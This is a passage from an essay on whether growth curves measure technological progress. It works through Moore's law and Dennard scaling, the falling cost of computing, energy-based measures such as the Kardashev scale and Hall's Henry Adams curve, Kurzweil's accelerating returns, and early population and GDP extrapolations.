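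336 billion / 2,300 ≈ 146 million

log₂(146 million) ≈ 27.1 doublings

55 years / 27.1 ≈ 2.03 years per doubling

This is very close to Moore's revised figure. Rubin is two pieces of silicon joined in one package, but counting only one of them removes one of the 27 doublings and raises the doubling time only to 2.11 years.

The choice of chips matters more over shorter periods. Semiconductor Engineering's *A Decade at the Ceiling* compares two Intel desktop processors, a Pentium 4 from 2004 with about 125 million transistors and a Core i7 from 2014 with about 1.4 billion. That is a doubling every 2.9 years. From the same Pentium 4 to Rubin, the doubling time is 1.9 years. The series returns to Moore's line only because it switches from a desktop chip to a far larger and more expensive data-centre chip. Moore's original series tracked chips with the lowest cost per component, so Rubin would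 not obviously belong in it.

Moore's method of splitting the growth into factors also works here. The 4004 covered about 12 square millimetres. Rubin has two halves, each roughly 850 square millimetres, which is about the most a chipmaking machine can print in one exposure. The extra area accounts for about 7 of the 27 doublings. The other 20 came from fitting more transistors into the same space, or one doubling every 2.75 years. Neither half can get much larger, so NVIDIA has to join pieces together to add more area.

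### Why smaller transistors were faster

For about thirty years, more transistors also meant a faster computer, because engineers shrank transistors according to a set of rules now called Dennard scaling. *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions* (Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues, 1974) set out these rules. Engineers divide a transistor's voltage and all its dimensions by a factor κ, and multiply by κ the concentration of the impurities that make silicon conduct. The electric fields inside then keep the same strength, so the smaller transistor works like the larger one. From one generation of chips to the next, κ was typically 1.4.

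| Property | Scaling factor | With κ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and width | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Voltage | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Switching delay | 1/κ | 0.71 |
| Area per transistor | 1/κ² | 0.51 |
| Power per transistor | 1/κ² | 0.51 |
| Power per unit of area | 1 | 1 |

Each generation could therefore have twice as many transistors in the same space, running 40 per cent faster, without producing more heat. Dennard and colleagues tested the rules with κ = 5. The measured behaviour of their small transistors closely matched that of the large ones once they adjusted the voltage and current scales by a factor of five.

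The last row of the table follows from a formula for the power a chip uses per unit of area. It is proportional to

N × C × V² × f

where N is the number of transistors in that area, C the capacitance (the charge needed for each volt), V the voltage and f the clock speed, the number of steps the chip takes per second. Under Dennard's rules N rises by κ², C falls by κ, V² falls by κ² and f rises by κ. The changes cancel out.

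Once the voltage can no longer fall, shrinking transistors raises the power used per unit of area. Dennard and colleagues had already noticed one part of a transistor's behaviour that did not scale. A transistor still leaks a little current below the voltage at which it switches on, and lowering that threshold makes the leakage grow exponentially. The National Research Council (2011) put the lowest practical threshold at 200 to 300 millivolts and noted that the supply voltage has to be at least three times as high. If the voltage stays fixed, shrinking the transistor's dimensions by another factor of κ = 1.4 doubles the power per unit of area if the clock speeds up as before, and raises it by 40 per cent even if the clock speed stays the same.

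Designers had little room left to absorb this. *The Future of Computing Performance* (National Research Council, 2011) reports that they had been raising clock speeds faster than Dennard's rules allowed, partly by breaking the processor's work into shorter steps. Chips were approaching 130 watts, about the most heat that air cooling can remove. Single-processor performance had grown by more than 50 per cent a year for sixteen years, but its growth slowed sharply in the early 2000s. According to AnandTech, Intel was talking about 10 GHz processors in 2002 but announced an era of multi-core chips in 2004. Between Intel's Pentium 4 of that year and its Core i7 of 2014, the transistor count rose elevenfold, while the clock speed rose only from 3.8 to 4.0 GHz.

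The Shape of Code's *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law* (2026) argues that without Dennard scaling, adding transistors would eventually have melted the chip. This explains the first three decades of growth in transistor counts well. But counts have kept rising in the twenty years since Dennard scaling ended, because designers held clock speeds down and found other uses for the extra transistors. Transistor counts needed Dennard scaling to work as a measure of speed, but it is less clear that they needed it to grow.

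### Many cores and specialised chips

Chipmakers used the extra transistors mainly to put several processors, called cores, on one chip. Extra cores help only with work that can run in parallel. If a tenth of a program has to run in sequence, four cores make it about three times as fast, and no number of cores can make it more than ten times as fast.

The effect shows up in standard processor tests, which measure both how quickly a machine finishes one task and how many tasks it completes in a given time. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, found that single-task speed improved more slowly after 2005, while the number of tasks completed kept rising at about its earlier rate until around 2015. Transistor counts therefore stopped being a good predictor of an ordinary program's speed about ten years before they stopped being a good predictor of how many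 tasks a server could handle.

AI suits parallel chips because training and running a model mostly involve multiplying big tables of numbers. Nvidia's Rubin GPU has 28,672 cores, according to TechSpot's *Nvidia reveals Rubin HPC, a GPU with 50,000+ CUDA cores* (2026), though each is much simpler than a core in a desktop processor. Rubin also has separate circuits just for multiplying tables.

With chips like these, performance can rise faster than the transistor count. Tech Briefs' *CES 2026* (2026) gives 208 billion transistors for Blackwell, NVIDIA's previous design, so Rubin has 62 per cent more. But SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia debuts Rubin chip with 336B transistors and 50 petaflops* (2026) reports that Rubin's peak speed for running AI models is five times as high, at 50 petaflops against 10 (a petaflop is a million billion calculations per second). These speeds are for calculations with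 very short, four-bit numbers, which are precise enough for much AI work but not for many other calculations. The improvement would be different on other tasks.

### The cost of a calculation

For a buyer, the most useful measure is often how much computing a dollar buys. This measure also works for machines that had no transistors, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil used it to extend Moore's law to earlier computers. The roboticist Hans Moravec used a similar measure to compare chips with brains.

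Coyle and Hampton matched the test scores of general-purpose processors (CPUs) with their inflation-adjusted prices. For GPUs, they used a separate dataset that starts in 2006. They report the rates as changes in base-10 logarithms, which the table converts to percentages.

| Period | Yearly fall in cost, CPUs | Time to halve | Yearly fall in cost, GPUs | Time to halve |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2000–2005 | 36% | 1.5 years | no data | no data |
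| 2005–2015 | 19% | 3.4 years | 28% | 2.1 years |
| 2015–2022 | 3% | 21 years | 17% | 3.7 years |

Coyle and Hampton conclude that the cost of computing kept falling and that the decline slowed only from the mid-2010s. The continued decline is clear, but their figures also show an earlier slowdown. The yearly fall in cost for CPUs roughly halved after 2005, which fits the timing of the end of Dennard scaling.

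How fast the combined cost fell after 2015 depends heavily on how much of the world's computing runs on GPUs, and Coyle and Hampton had no data on that. The cost fell by about 4 per cent a year if the GPU share reached 5 per cent by 2022, and by about 17 per cent a year if it reached 50 per cent. The GPU column matters most for forecasting AI, but a company running payroll software would have seen much less improvement.

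Prices also reflect demand. On one of the four CPU tests, which measures how fast a machine completes a single task involving decimal numbers, the cost of computing rose by about 15 per cent a year after 2015, even though processors did not get worse at arithmetic. Coyle and Hampton suggest that demand from uses such as AI pushed prices up, and that the shortages after 2020 may have added to the effect. Transistor counts and clock speeds avoid this problem, but they don't measure the cost of a calculation.

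### What kept the line straight

*Computing beyond Moore’s Law* calls Moore's observation an economic theory, "far from a physical law". The trend was regular partly because people tried to keep it going. The Computer History Museum describes Moore's observation as a self-fulfilling prophecy that gave engineers a schedule to meet.

A shared schedule was valuable because no company makes a chip alone. A new generation of chips needs new printing machines, chemicals and design software, and a supplier that has its part ready two years early has nobody to sell it to. From the 1990s the industry published roadmaps that listed what each part of the process had to achieve and by when. A company that expected its rivals to keep to the schedule had a strong reason to keep to it too. Ships built for the Panama Canal had regular widths for a similar reason, since shipowners all designed to the same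 published width limit.

Meeting the schedule took more and more people. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimated that the number of researchers working on chips had grown eighteenfold since 1971, while the yearly growth in transistor counts had stayed at about 35 per cent. Scott Alexander explained on his earlier blog, Slate Star Codex, that this makes the average researcher one-eighteenth as productive as in 1971.

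Many people at a conference on the work objected that it compared a percentage growth rate with a number of researchers. If transistor counts and researcher numbers both grow exponentially, one could equally well say that they have risen together. Michael Webb, one of Bloom's co-authors, replied that discoveries naturally produce percentage improvements. A new material that lets engineers fit 5 per cent more transistors on a chip does so whether the chip had a hundred or a million before. A constant number of equally productive researchers should therefore produce a constant percentage growth rate, but keeping the rate constant in chips took an eighteenfold increase in researchers.

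A rough calculation shows how much of the straight line may have depended on hiring more researchers. If the eighteenfold rise is spread over 22 doublings, or 44 years at Moore's rate, each doubling needs about 14 per cent more work than the one before. If the number of researchers had stayed at its 1971 level, the first doubling would still have taken two years, but the next would have taken 2.3 and the one after that 2.6. After 44 years the transistor count would have doubled about 11 times instead of 22, a 2,000-fold increase instead of a 4-million-fold one, and each further doubling would have taken more than eight years. This calculation makes the simplifying assumption that difficulty depends only on how far the technology has advanced.

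Alexander thinks it is normal, not alarming, for rapidly increasing effort to produce steady growth. He points out that Bloom and colleagues found much the same in farming, where research effort rose by a factor of between 6 and 24 while soybean yields kept growing at about 1 per cent a year. They estimate that the number of researchers in the whole American economy has risen about 25-fold since 1930. If economic growth had risen in proportion, it would have gone from 2 per cent a year in 1930 to 50 per cent. Alexander also notes that sceptics of Moore's law have a poor record. Someone in 1970 who dismissed a million transistors on a chip as absurd would have been wrong within about twenty years.

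That record is a good reason not to expect the trend to end while the industry keeps expanding its research, but it gives less reason to think the trend would continue without that expansion. Using Moore's law to predict when chips will reach a given transistor count assumes that companies will keep finding the money and people. If they stopped, the prediction would fail even if physics allowed smaller transistors. The world would eventually run out of people to hire, though Alexander suggests that AI systems could one day do the research themselves.

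### Smil's objection

Even a perfectly reliable Moore's law would describe only one technology. In IEEE Spectrum's *Moore’s Curse*, the energy scholar Vaclav Smil argues that the success of chips has given people unreasonable expectations of everything else. He calculated growth rates for technologies that modern life depends on:

| Measure | Period | Change per year | Time to double or halve |
|---|---|---|---|
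| US corn yields | since 1950 | +2% | 35 years |
| Efficiency of steam turbine generators | 20th century | +1.5% | 47 years |
| Efficiency of indoor lighting | 1881–2014 | +2.6% | 27 years |
| Fuel economy of new US cars | 1973–2014 | +2.5% | 28 years |
| Energy used to make a ton of steel | 1950–2010 | −1.7% | 41 years |
| Speed of intercontinental travel | 1900–1958 | +5.6% | 12 to 13 years |

Travel speed has barely changed since the Boeing 707 of 1958. Smil compares these rates with a doubling of transistor counts every 18 months, a figure that appears in neither of Moore's papers. Using two years instead makes little difference to the argument. At 2 per cent a year, corn yields would have tripled between the 4004 and Rubin, while transistor counts rose 146-million-fold.

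The comparison is slightly unfair to turbines, because no generator can turn more than 100 per cent of its fuel's energy into electricity. The best modern gas plants convert about 60 per cent, so their efficiency cannot double again. The number of transistors on a chip started much further from any physical limit. But this difference supports Smil's main point, since it is one reason most technologies cannot follow the same curve as chips.

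AI belongs to the part of the economy that chips dominate. Coyle and Hampton note that recent AI systems need large amounts of computing, so cheaper chips let a developer train a larger model for the same money. Computing power is therefore a much closer measure of progress in AI than in farming or air travel. But transistors per chip account for only part of the computing power available for AI, because companies can also buy more chips. The total capacity of AI chips has grown faster than the number of transistors on a single chip.

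Even given that reply, computing power does not measure what AI can do or how AI affects the economy. Better algorithms can get the same result with fewer calculations. Coyle and Hampton conclude that computing power is not what holds back productivity. They think the main obstacle is that businesses have to reorganise before they can use it well. In drug research, too, a tool improved faster than the results people wanted from it.

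AI also depends on some of the slow technologies on Smil's list. Data centres need electricity, and turbines generate much of the world's supply. NVIDIA now designs for customers who are limited by the power available at a site. It advertises that Rubin can do up to ten times as much AI work as Blackwell with the same energy, and that a control system lets a data centre install up to 40 per cent more GPUs without a larger power supply.

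## Does energy use measure technological capability?

Things as different as ships, chips and farms all need energy, so a forecaster who wants one number for technology as a whole might use the amount of energy a society consumes. The essayist Tanner Greer, drawing on Vaclav Smil's work, argues for this measure on his blog, The Scholar's Stage. He reasons that everything people grow, build, light or move takes energy, and that wealth is simply energy consumption packaged as goods and services.

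The anthropologist Leslie White had turned a similar idea into a law in 1943. White held that culture, meaning the sum of what humans do and know, advances as people harness more energy or use it more efficiently:

C = E × T

In White's formula, C = E × T, C is the level of cultural development, E is the energy harnessed per person per year, and T is the efficiency of the tools that use it. A society that doubles both its energy per person and its efficiency scores four times as high. White reasoned that technology exists to help people survive, which he saw as a matter of capturing energy and using it to meet human needs. Most later charts plot E alone, because statisticians record fuel and electricity use but have no measure of a whole society's efficiency.

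### The Kardashev scale

In 1964 the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev classified civilisations by the total power they use. Type I has a "technological level close to the level presently attained on the earth" (quoted in Ćirković 2016) and uses about 4 × 10^12 watts. Type II uses the whole output of its star, and Type III uses the output of its galaxy. Kardashev wanted to know how strong a radio signal each type could send across space, and power is the right measure for that. Later writers turned his types into a general scale of advancement.

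The continuous version, usually credited to the astronomer Carl Sagan, is

K = (log₁₀ P − 6) / 10

where P is power in watts. Sagan's 1973 book contains no such equation. It puts Type 1.0 at 10^16 watts and Type 1.1 at 10^17, and other people worked out the formula from there.

The Energy Institute's *Statistical Review of World Energy 2026* (2026) puts the world's energy supply in 2025 at just over 600 exajoules, or 6 × 10^20 joules. Dividing by the number of seconds in a year gives humanity's present value:

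P = (6 × 10^20) / (3.16 × 10^7) ≈ 1.9 × 10^13 watts

K = (13.28 − 6) / 10 ≈ 0.73

Humanity's rating on Carl Sagan's version of the Kardashev scale was about 0.58 in 1800 and 0.67 in 1965. Energy use has grown 30-fold since 1800 and would have to grow another 500-fold for the rating to reach 1.

The date when humanity reaches Type I depends on the growth rate and on how Type I is defined. At the 1 per cent annual growth that Kardashev assumed, K reaches 1 in about 2655, and at 2 per cent in about 2341. *The Search for Technosignatures* (2026) extrapolates from growth since 1975 and gives a date of about 2500, but its version of the formula sets Type I almost four times as high, at 3.8 × 10^16 watts. By Kardashev's own definition, humanity had already reached Type I in 1964. None of these levels corresponds to a particular new ability.

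The shape of the curve is just as uncertain. In *Kardashev's Conundrum*, Gurovich (2026) fitted an exponential curve to world energy data from 1965 to 2024 and found growth of 2.0 per cent a year, twice Kardashev's rate. A straight line fitted the data equally well. The exponential reaches Type II in roughly 1,500 years, and the straight line reaches it in 1.6 million billion years.

Exponential growth in energy use would also have to stop, however ingenious people were, because all the energy they use ends up as heat. *Projections of Earth's Technosphere* (2024) cites an estimate that growth of 1 per cent a year would make the Earth uninhabitable in about a thousand years, whatever the energy source. By then people would be releasing more than twice as much energy as the planet receives from the sun. The same paper suggests that advances such as general AI could raise efficiency so quickly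 that technology kept developing without an exponentially growing energy supply. If so, capability would rise while K stayed the same.

### The Henry Adams curve

The computer scientist and futurist J. Storrs Hall is responsible for the best-known energy curve of recent years. In *Running on Empty* (2021), a chapter of his book *Where Is My Flying Car?*, he argues that usable energy has grown by about 7 per cent a year since the first steam engines 300 years ago. This matches Henry Adams's ten-year doubling, and Hall named the curve after him. He divides the growth into three factors:

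1.03 (population) × 1.02 (efficiency) × 1.02 (energy per person) ≈ 1.07

Hall's chart shows only the last factor, American energy use per person, which grew steadily at 2 per cent a year until the 1970s and then went flat. He blames the flattening for the failure of many mid-century predictions, including flying cars.

*The Gee-Whiz Energy Graph* (2022) checks the chart against fuller American data. Energy use stayed at about 4 kilowatts per person for most of the nineteenth century, rose in spurts between 1897 and 1973, peaked at 12 kilowatts in 1979 and has since drifted down to about 10. So energy use did flatten, as the chart shows, but it had not grown by 2 per cent a year for centuries before that. Growth averaged 1.4 per cent a year from 1897 to 1973, and less over any longer period.

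Hall's curve fits as well as it does because it is not a plain exponential. He added a constant:

energy per person = 2.5 kW + a × 1.02^t

When the total is 5 kilowatts, half of it is constant and the other half grows by 2 per cent a year, so the total grows by only 1 per cent a year. The chart's vertical axis starts at 2 kilowatts, which makes the constant hard to notice.

Hall argues in defence that firewood, America's largest energy source until the 1880s, should not count, since Thomas Jefferson burned plenty of it and still had to break the ice on his washbasin on winter mornings. An open fire does waste most of its heat, but that is a reason to count only the useful heat, not to leave wood out entirely. If wood is left out, every household that switched from wood to coal appears to have gained energy it never had before. Energy use per person also cannot have grown at 2 per cent a year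 since the first steam engines. At that rate, 12 kilowatts per person in 1979 implies about 60 watts in 1712, which is less than the 100 watts an adult gets from food.

The 7 per cent figure has also caused confusion. The economist Robin Hanson, who endorses Hall's thesis on his blog Overcoming Bias, writes that Americans would now use about 30 times as much energy per person if the trend before 1970 had continued. Fifty years of growth at 7 per cent gives a factor of 29, but that rate includes growth in population and efficiency. At 2 per cent, energy per person would have risen 2.7-fold, and at the measured 1.4 per cent it would have doubled.

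World energy use has kept growing. It rose by 1.7 per cent in 2025, to a record high, and the average person now uses about 2.3 kilowatts, up from 1.5 in 1965.

### An hour of light

Energy statistics mostly count primary energy, such as the heat content of coal before anyone burns it. Machines turn only part of that energy into useful work, which then provides the services people want, such as a warm room or a journey. In its foreword to the Energy Institute's review, the think tank Ember says that two-thirds of the world's energy supply is wasted as heat, and that an electric car needs less than a third of the energy of one with a combustion engine. A country that replaced all its petrol cars with electric ones would therefore score lower on an energy-based scale, although its people could travel just as far.

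Lighting is the best-documented case. In *Long Run Trends in Energy Services, 1300-2000*, Fouquet and Pearson (2005) estimated how much light people in Britain got from each kilowatt-hour. The last column of the table shows the calculated energy needed for an hour of light at 1,000 lumens. That is the light of about 77 candles, based on the figure of 13 lumens per candle in the BBC's *Why the falling cost of light matters*.

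| Year | Lumen-hours per kilowatt-hour | Energy for an hour at 1,000 lumens |
|---|---|---|
| 1800 | 36 | 28 kWh |
| 1850 | 190 | 5.3 kWh |
| 1900 | 500 | 2.0 kWh |
| 1950 | 11,600 | 0.09 kWh |
| 2000 | 25,000 | 0.04 kWh |

The later figures count electricity and leave out the fuel lost in generating it. If a power station turns 40 per cent of its fuel into electricity, the hour of light in 2000 took about 0.1 kilowatt-hours of fuel. Even so, the same light took nearly 300 times as much energy in 1800.

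Meanwhile the price of light fell to less than a three-thousandth of its 1800 level, and the average person in Britain came to use 6,500 times as much of it, according to *Seven centuries of energy services*. Dividing 6,500 by the roughly 700-fold gain in efficiency gives only about a ninefold rise in the energy each person used for lighting. Visualizing Energy's *Long run consumption and price of energy services in the United Kingdom* puts the increase in light at nearly 2,000-fold by 2010, which would mean about three times the energy. On either estimate, a chart of lighting energy would show almost none of the improvement.

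Even the ninefold rise depended on people using far more light as it became cheaper, which economists call the rebound effect. If they had used only as much light as in 1800, the energy used for lighting would have fallen by more than 99 per cent, and lighting technology would have appeared to collapse if measured by energy use.

White's formula does better here because it includes efficiency. Nine times the energy at 700 times the efficiency gives roughly the 6,500-fold increase in light. But the formula requires a single T for a whole society. Fouquet and Pearson estimate that between 1800 and 2000, efficiency rose about 8-fold in heating, 700-fold in lighting and 2,000-fold in passenger transport. A single T would be hard to choose because any average of these depends on how much weight each service gets.

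Efficiency can also fall when technology improves. When British households moved from open hearths to fireplaces with chimneys, the share of their fuel's energy they got as heat fell from 13.5 per cent to about 11. They switched because the chimney took the smoke out of the room and let them burn cheap coal.

Measuring in money has the same problem. In *Do Real Output and Real Wage Measures Capture Reality*, Nordhaus (1994) compared the price of light itself with a traditional price index for lighting and found that the index had overstated price growth since 1800 by a factor of between 900 and 1,600.

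### Measuring what machines can do

In *A functional approach for studying technological progress*, Koh and Magee (2008) tried to avoid these problems by measuring what devices can do with energy rather than how much energy society uses. They chose three functions: storing energy, transporting it and transforming it from one form into another, as an engine does. For most measures, they divided the output by something engineers try to minimize, such as weight, volume or cost. They then fitted an exponential curve to the best values achieved over time by any technology. Most of the series run from the late nineteenth century to the early 2000s, though stored energy per dollar starts in 1950.

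| Function | Measure | Improvement per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Storage | Watt-hours per kilogram | 2.8% | 25 years |
| Storage | Watt-hours per litre | 3.7% | 19 years |
| Storage | Watt-hours per dollar | 3.1% | 23 years |
| Transport | Watts × kilometres | 13.2% | 6 years |
| Transport | Watts × kilometres per dollar | 4.3% | 16 years |
| Transformation | Watts per kilogram | 5.3% | 13 years |
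| Transformation | Watts per litre | 4.6% | 15 years |
| Transformation | Watts per dollar | 6.4% | 11 years |

Information technology improved much faster on comparable measures, by 19 to 37 per cent a year. Its fast growth goes back to the telegraph of the 1850s and the calculating machines of the 1890s, so the difference is not due to its being newer. Koh and Magee tentatively suggest that it improved faster because engineers can improve one part of an information system without redesigning the rest. The parts of an engine affect each other through heat and other losses, so a change to one usually forces changes to others.

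These measures improve on total energy use because a lighter battery counts as progress even if nobody uses more electricity, and the trend continues when one technology replaces another. Nobody had published such a measure for energy transport before, so its steady growth is very unlikely to have come from engineers working to a known schedule, as the growth described by Moore's law partly did.

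The results still depend on what Koh and Magee chose to include. Their storage series covers batteries, flywheels and capacitors but leaves out fuels, even though they acknowledge that fuels are clearly superior. The best battery in their data held 190 watt-hours per kilogram, while petrol holds about 12,000. If they had included petrol, the record for energy per kilogram would have stayed flat throughout the twentieth century. A poor technology can also improve quickly. Energy per kilogram in capacitors rose by about 15 per cent a year, but they still held only roughly a hundredth as much as the best batteries.

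Gurovich proposes a different adjustment, because power alone gives a wasteful civilisation the same score as one that uses that power for sophisticated computing. He divides world energy production by the number of calculations that Bitcoin's computers perform each second. This ratio changed about a hundred-trillion-fold between 2009 and 2024. Energy production rose by only about 30 per cent in that time, so almost all of the change came from Bitcoin mining.

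### Why American energy use stopped rising

Greer, following Smil, thinks technology stalled. On this account, inventors produced most of the machines that run the modern world between 1867 and 1914, including the steam turbine, the internal combustion engine and the electric motor. In Smil's thought experiment, engineers brought from 1800 to 1900 would have found the electric system almost incomprehensible, but the creators of that system would have recognised nearly every major part of the grid in 2000. Americans spent the decades after 1914 bringing these inventions to everyone, and by the 1970s they had largely finished. Energy use kept growing in countries such as China because they were still adopting them.

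This fits both the American plateau and the continued growth elsewhere. But if invention slowed in 1914, American energy use kept rising for about sixty more years. So even on the interpretation most favorable to energy use as a measure, the curve tracked how widely people had adopted old inventions and did not show when new ones became scarcer. Greer also discounts computers because they do not change the energy or materials that a society runs on, so his choice of measure already assumes his conclusion.

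Koh and Magee's data are hard to reconcile with a general stall in energy technology. Of the 14 measures in their two studies, only one, engine power per dollar, showed clear signs of levelling off. It had barely improved for 60 years, possibly because buyers and regulators also wanted engines that were quieter, cleaner and more economical.

Others think progress moved to areas that energy use does not measure. Walter Russell Mead, writing for the Hudson Institute, gives the example of working from home. The average commuter in the New York area spent 375 minutes a week travelling in 2019. During the pandemic, these people did essentially the same work without travelling, which Mead counts as a 15.6 per cent gain in efficiency. Standard productivity figures miss this gain because they leave out commuting time, and an energy chart would show the fuel saved as a decline. More broadly, the Energy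 Institute reports that the world economy has grown 14-fold in 75 years, while energy use has grown sixfold.

Hall replies that although a computer running on a couple of AAA batteries does 10,000 times as much computation as one that used a kilowatt in 1970, he thinks the benefit to people who don't work with computers, such as waitresses and truck drivers, has been minor or even negative. The timing is also a problem, because information technology had been improving rapidly for a century before energy use flattened. Koh and Magee offer a partial answer. A technology can improve faster than the alternatives for a long time before the difference matters. For example, electronic and mechanical storage became cheaper than printing on paper only around 1990.

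Hall blames regulation. In the passages Hanson quotes, Hall says that rules made both nuclear power and parts for certified aircraft ten times as expensive. The best evidence for this view is that countries gave up things they already knew how to do. Marginal Revolution's *The Anti-Promethean Backlash* (2022) lists Moon landings, supersonic airliners and new nuclear plants, and compares the retreat to Ming China's abandonment of its treasure fleets. An essay from the Niskanen Center argues instead that as people became more secure, they came to care less about material goods and more about their surroundings.

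Prices explain when growth in energy use per person ended better than regulation does. Growth ended in 1973, the year of the first oil shock, and energy use per person peaked in 1979, the year of the second. But prices cannot fully explain the change, because growth did not return to its old rate when oil became cheap again in the mid-1980s. Regulation does not easily explain this either. France built enough reactors to supply most of its electricity, and its energy use per person levelled off too. No rule stopped American households from heating larger rooms or driving further. Most likely, high prices led people to look for ways to use energy more efficiently, and they kept looking after prices fell, while most households already had the machines that use the most energy.

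If prices or regulation caused the plateau, the chart shows how much energy Americans chose or were allowed to use, and is little evidence of what their engineers could build. A new rise would be just as ambiguous. Electricity demand is now growing faster than total energy supply, partly because of data centres for AI, but if energy use were the measure of capability, a chip that did the same work with half the power would count as a decline.

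## Can many technologies be put on one accelerating curve?

Ships stopped growing, single processors stopped getting much faster, and American energy use per person stopped rising. Ray Kurzweil accepts that any one technology levels off but argues that progress as a whole does not. Under his law of accelerating returns, set out in a 1999 book, each technology follows an S-curve, and by the time it flattens, engineers have used what they learned from it to start on a successor. He calls this pattern "a cascade of S-curves" (quoted in Fisher and Severini, *Making AI Inevitable*, 2025). Each curve in the cascade is steeper than the one before, so the envelope, a line drawn over the tops of all the curves, rises exponentially or faster.

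Henry Adams had made a similar claim a century earlier, when he extended a growth rate for coal to human thought. Kurzweil added a mechanism. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the world's knowledge of how to build computers. He assumes that better knowledge gives proportionally better computers, and that better computers produce new knowledge proportionally faster:

V = a × W

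dW/dt = b × V

Together these give dW/dt = a × b × W, which is exponential growth. Kurzweil then adds N, the amount people spend on computing, which also grows exponentially:

dW/dt = a × b × N × W

The growth rate now rises over time. If spending doubles every ten years and knowledge starts with a doubling time of three years, the doubling time falls to 18 months after ten years and to nine months after twenty. Unlike a hyperbola, this curve never reaches infinity. The Singularity, which Kurzweil expects around 2045, is therefore a level he chose on the curve rather than a date when the curve becomes infinite.

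The second assumption is the weak one. It implies that a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge, but chip companies needed eighteen times as many researchers to keep Moore's law going.

### Kurzweil's two charts

Kurzweil's best evidence is a chart of the calculations per second that $1,000 has bought since 1900. It spans five kinds of machine: electromechanical calculators, then computers built from relays, vacuum tubes, separate transistors, and finally chips. Moore's law applies only to chips. By his figures, the calculations per second that $1,000 bought doubled about every three years before 1950 and about every year by the end of the century.

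The chart is impressive because the trend continued through four changes of technology, and no industry roadmap connected relays to vacuum tubes. But someone has to choose which machines to plot. In an updated version covering 120 years, the seven most recent points are all NVIDIA GPUs. Kurzweil could fairly say that GPUs have succeeded ordinary processors, but they suit only some kinds of work. Even for GPUs, Coyle and Hampton found a halving time of 3.7 years after 2015, which is longer than the doubling time on Kurzweil's chart for the years before 1950.

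Koh and Magee's energy data support only part of the law. Performance kept improving as one technology replaced another, as expected in a cascade of S-curves, but it improved at a steady rate instead of accelerating.

Kurzweil drew a second chart that combines milestones from the origin of life to the personal computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each milestone happened and the vertical axis shows the time until the next one, both on logarithmic scales. The points fall close to a straight line, and the gaps between milestones shrink towards zero as the line approaches the present. When critics said he had picked the milestones to suit his argument, he plotted fifteen lists that other people had compiled and got much the same line.

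The fifteen lists do not remove the problem, because part of the line comes from the way the chart works. An event 1,000 years ago cannot have a gap of more than 1,000 years after it, or the next event would be in the future. People also list recent events in finer detail. If someone names one milestone from each of 1,000,000, 100,000, 10,000, 1,000 and 100 years ago, the gaps are 900,000, 90,000, 9,000 and 900 years, which make a straight line. A scholar in 1500 who chose milestones the same way would have drawn the same line, with the gaps shrinking toward 1500 instead of the present.

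The chart would be better evidence if its compilers had used a fixed rule for what counts as a milestone. No one has a scale for comparing the first multicellular animals with the telephone. Kurzweil estimated in a 2001 essay that the twenty-first century would bring 20,000 years of progress "at today's rate," but no one can measure a year of progress either.

### Modis and the ceiling

Theodore Modis, a physicist who forecasts with S-curves, has been Kurzweil's most persistent critic, although much of the data behind Kurzweil's milestones came from Modis's own research. Modis argues that anything subject to competition eventually meets a limit. He therefore interprets the acceleration in Kurzweil's charts as the first half of one very large S-curve and expects a slowdown in the second half.

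According to Fisher and Severini, Kurzweil replies that he and his critic disagree only about how long the curve will take to level off. He thus accepts that it is an S-curve, and the remaining dispute is about how high its ceiling is. That ceiling is hard to estimate from early data, so neither man could win the argument by fitting another curve to the same milestones.

Modis's own record shows how hard it is to predict where a logistic curve will level off. He says he has probably carried out "the greatest number of logistic fits" of anyone, and in 2005 he fitted one to the spread of the internet that levelled off at about 72 per cent of the population. About 92 per cent of Americans now use the internet, and the share is still rising. Modis had called the forecast notional, but internet use should be an easy case, because a percentage cannot exceed 100. Predicting a ceiling for technology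 as a whole is harder, because no one knows even what units to measure it in.

### A population curve with an explanation

Other forecasters avoid choosing milestones by using a single total, such as world population. This makes some sense for most of history, because better farming and tools mainly led to more people rather than richer ones.

For their 1960 curve, von Foerster and colleagues collected 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958 and discarded any that seemed to copy another. They also had a theory. Animals in a crowded environment compete, so their growth slows as their numbers rise. People can communicate and cooperate, so a larger population might overcome more of the obstacles to its own growth. The least-squares fit was

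N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

where N is the population and t the year. The typical error was about 7 per cent. The doubling time at any date is roughly half the time left until 2026.87, the point in November 2026 where the curve reaches infinity. The margin of error on that date was five and a half years.

World population is about 8 billion, so the forecast failed completely, but it took a long time to fail. Willms notes in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026* that population was still ahead of the curve in 1994, halfway between the forecast and the predicted date. The table compares the formula with approximate actual figures.

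| Year | Population, formula | Population, actual | Annual growth, formula | Annual growth, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1968 | 3.2 billion | 3.5 billion | 1.7% | 2.1% |
| 1994 | 5.6 billion | 5.7 billion | 3.0% | 1.5% |
| 2010 | 10.9 billion | 7.0 billion | 5.9% | 1.2% |
| 2020 | 27 billion | 7.9 billion | 14% | 1.0% |

Population growth peaked in 1968 and fell below the formula's rate during the 1970s. The formula still looked very accurate in 1994 if one compared only population totals, but actual growth was already half what it required. A formula's failure shows up earlier in growth rates than in totals, at least where the figures are good enough to calculate a growth rate.

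### World output, and what its early figures are worth

Since population growth slowed, forecasters have preferred world output, the value of everything people produce in a year. The economist Brad DeLong built the first series that goes back a million years by multiplying estimates of population by rough estimates of income per person. His 1998 paper *Estimates of World GDP, One Million B.C.-Present* (reprinted by Equitable Growth in 2014) explains that the population estimates mostly agree, although one for about 5000 BC differs from the rest by a factor of eight.

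The main datasets agree partly because they share a source. What We Owe the Future's *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history* (2023) traces them and finds that they rely on McEvedy and Jones's *Atlas of World Population History* (1978) for much of the period before 1500. McEvedy and Jones wrote that "we haven't just pulled numbers out of the sky. Well, not often." DeLong still introduces his long-run figures to students as "guesstimates, and guesses" in *WEEK 2* (DeLong, 2026), the notes for an economic history course.

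Before 1800 most people lived close to subsistence, so the early output figures are largely population figures multiplied by a constant. One widely used series starts in 10,000 BCE with output of $1.6 billion, which is 4 million people times $400 a year. If a curve fits both population and output over thousands of years, the two fits should therefore count as one piece of evidence.

### Hanson's growth modes

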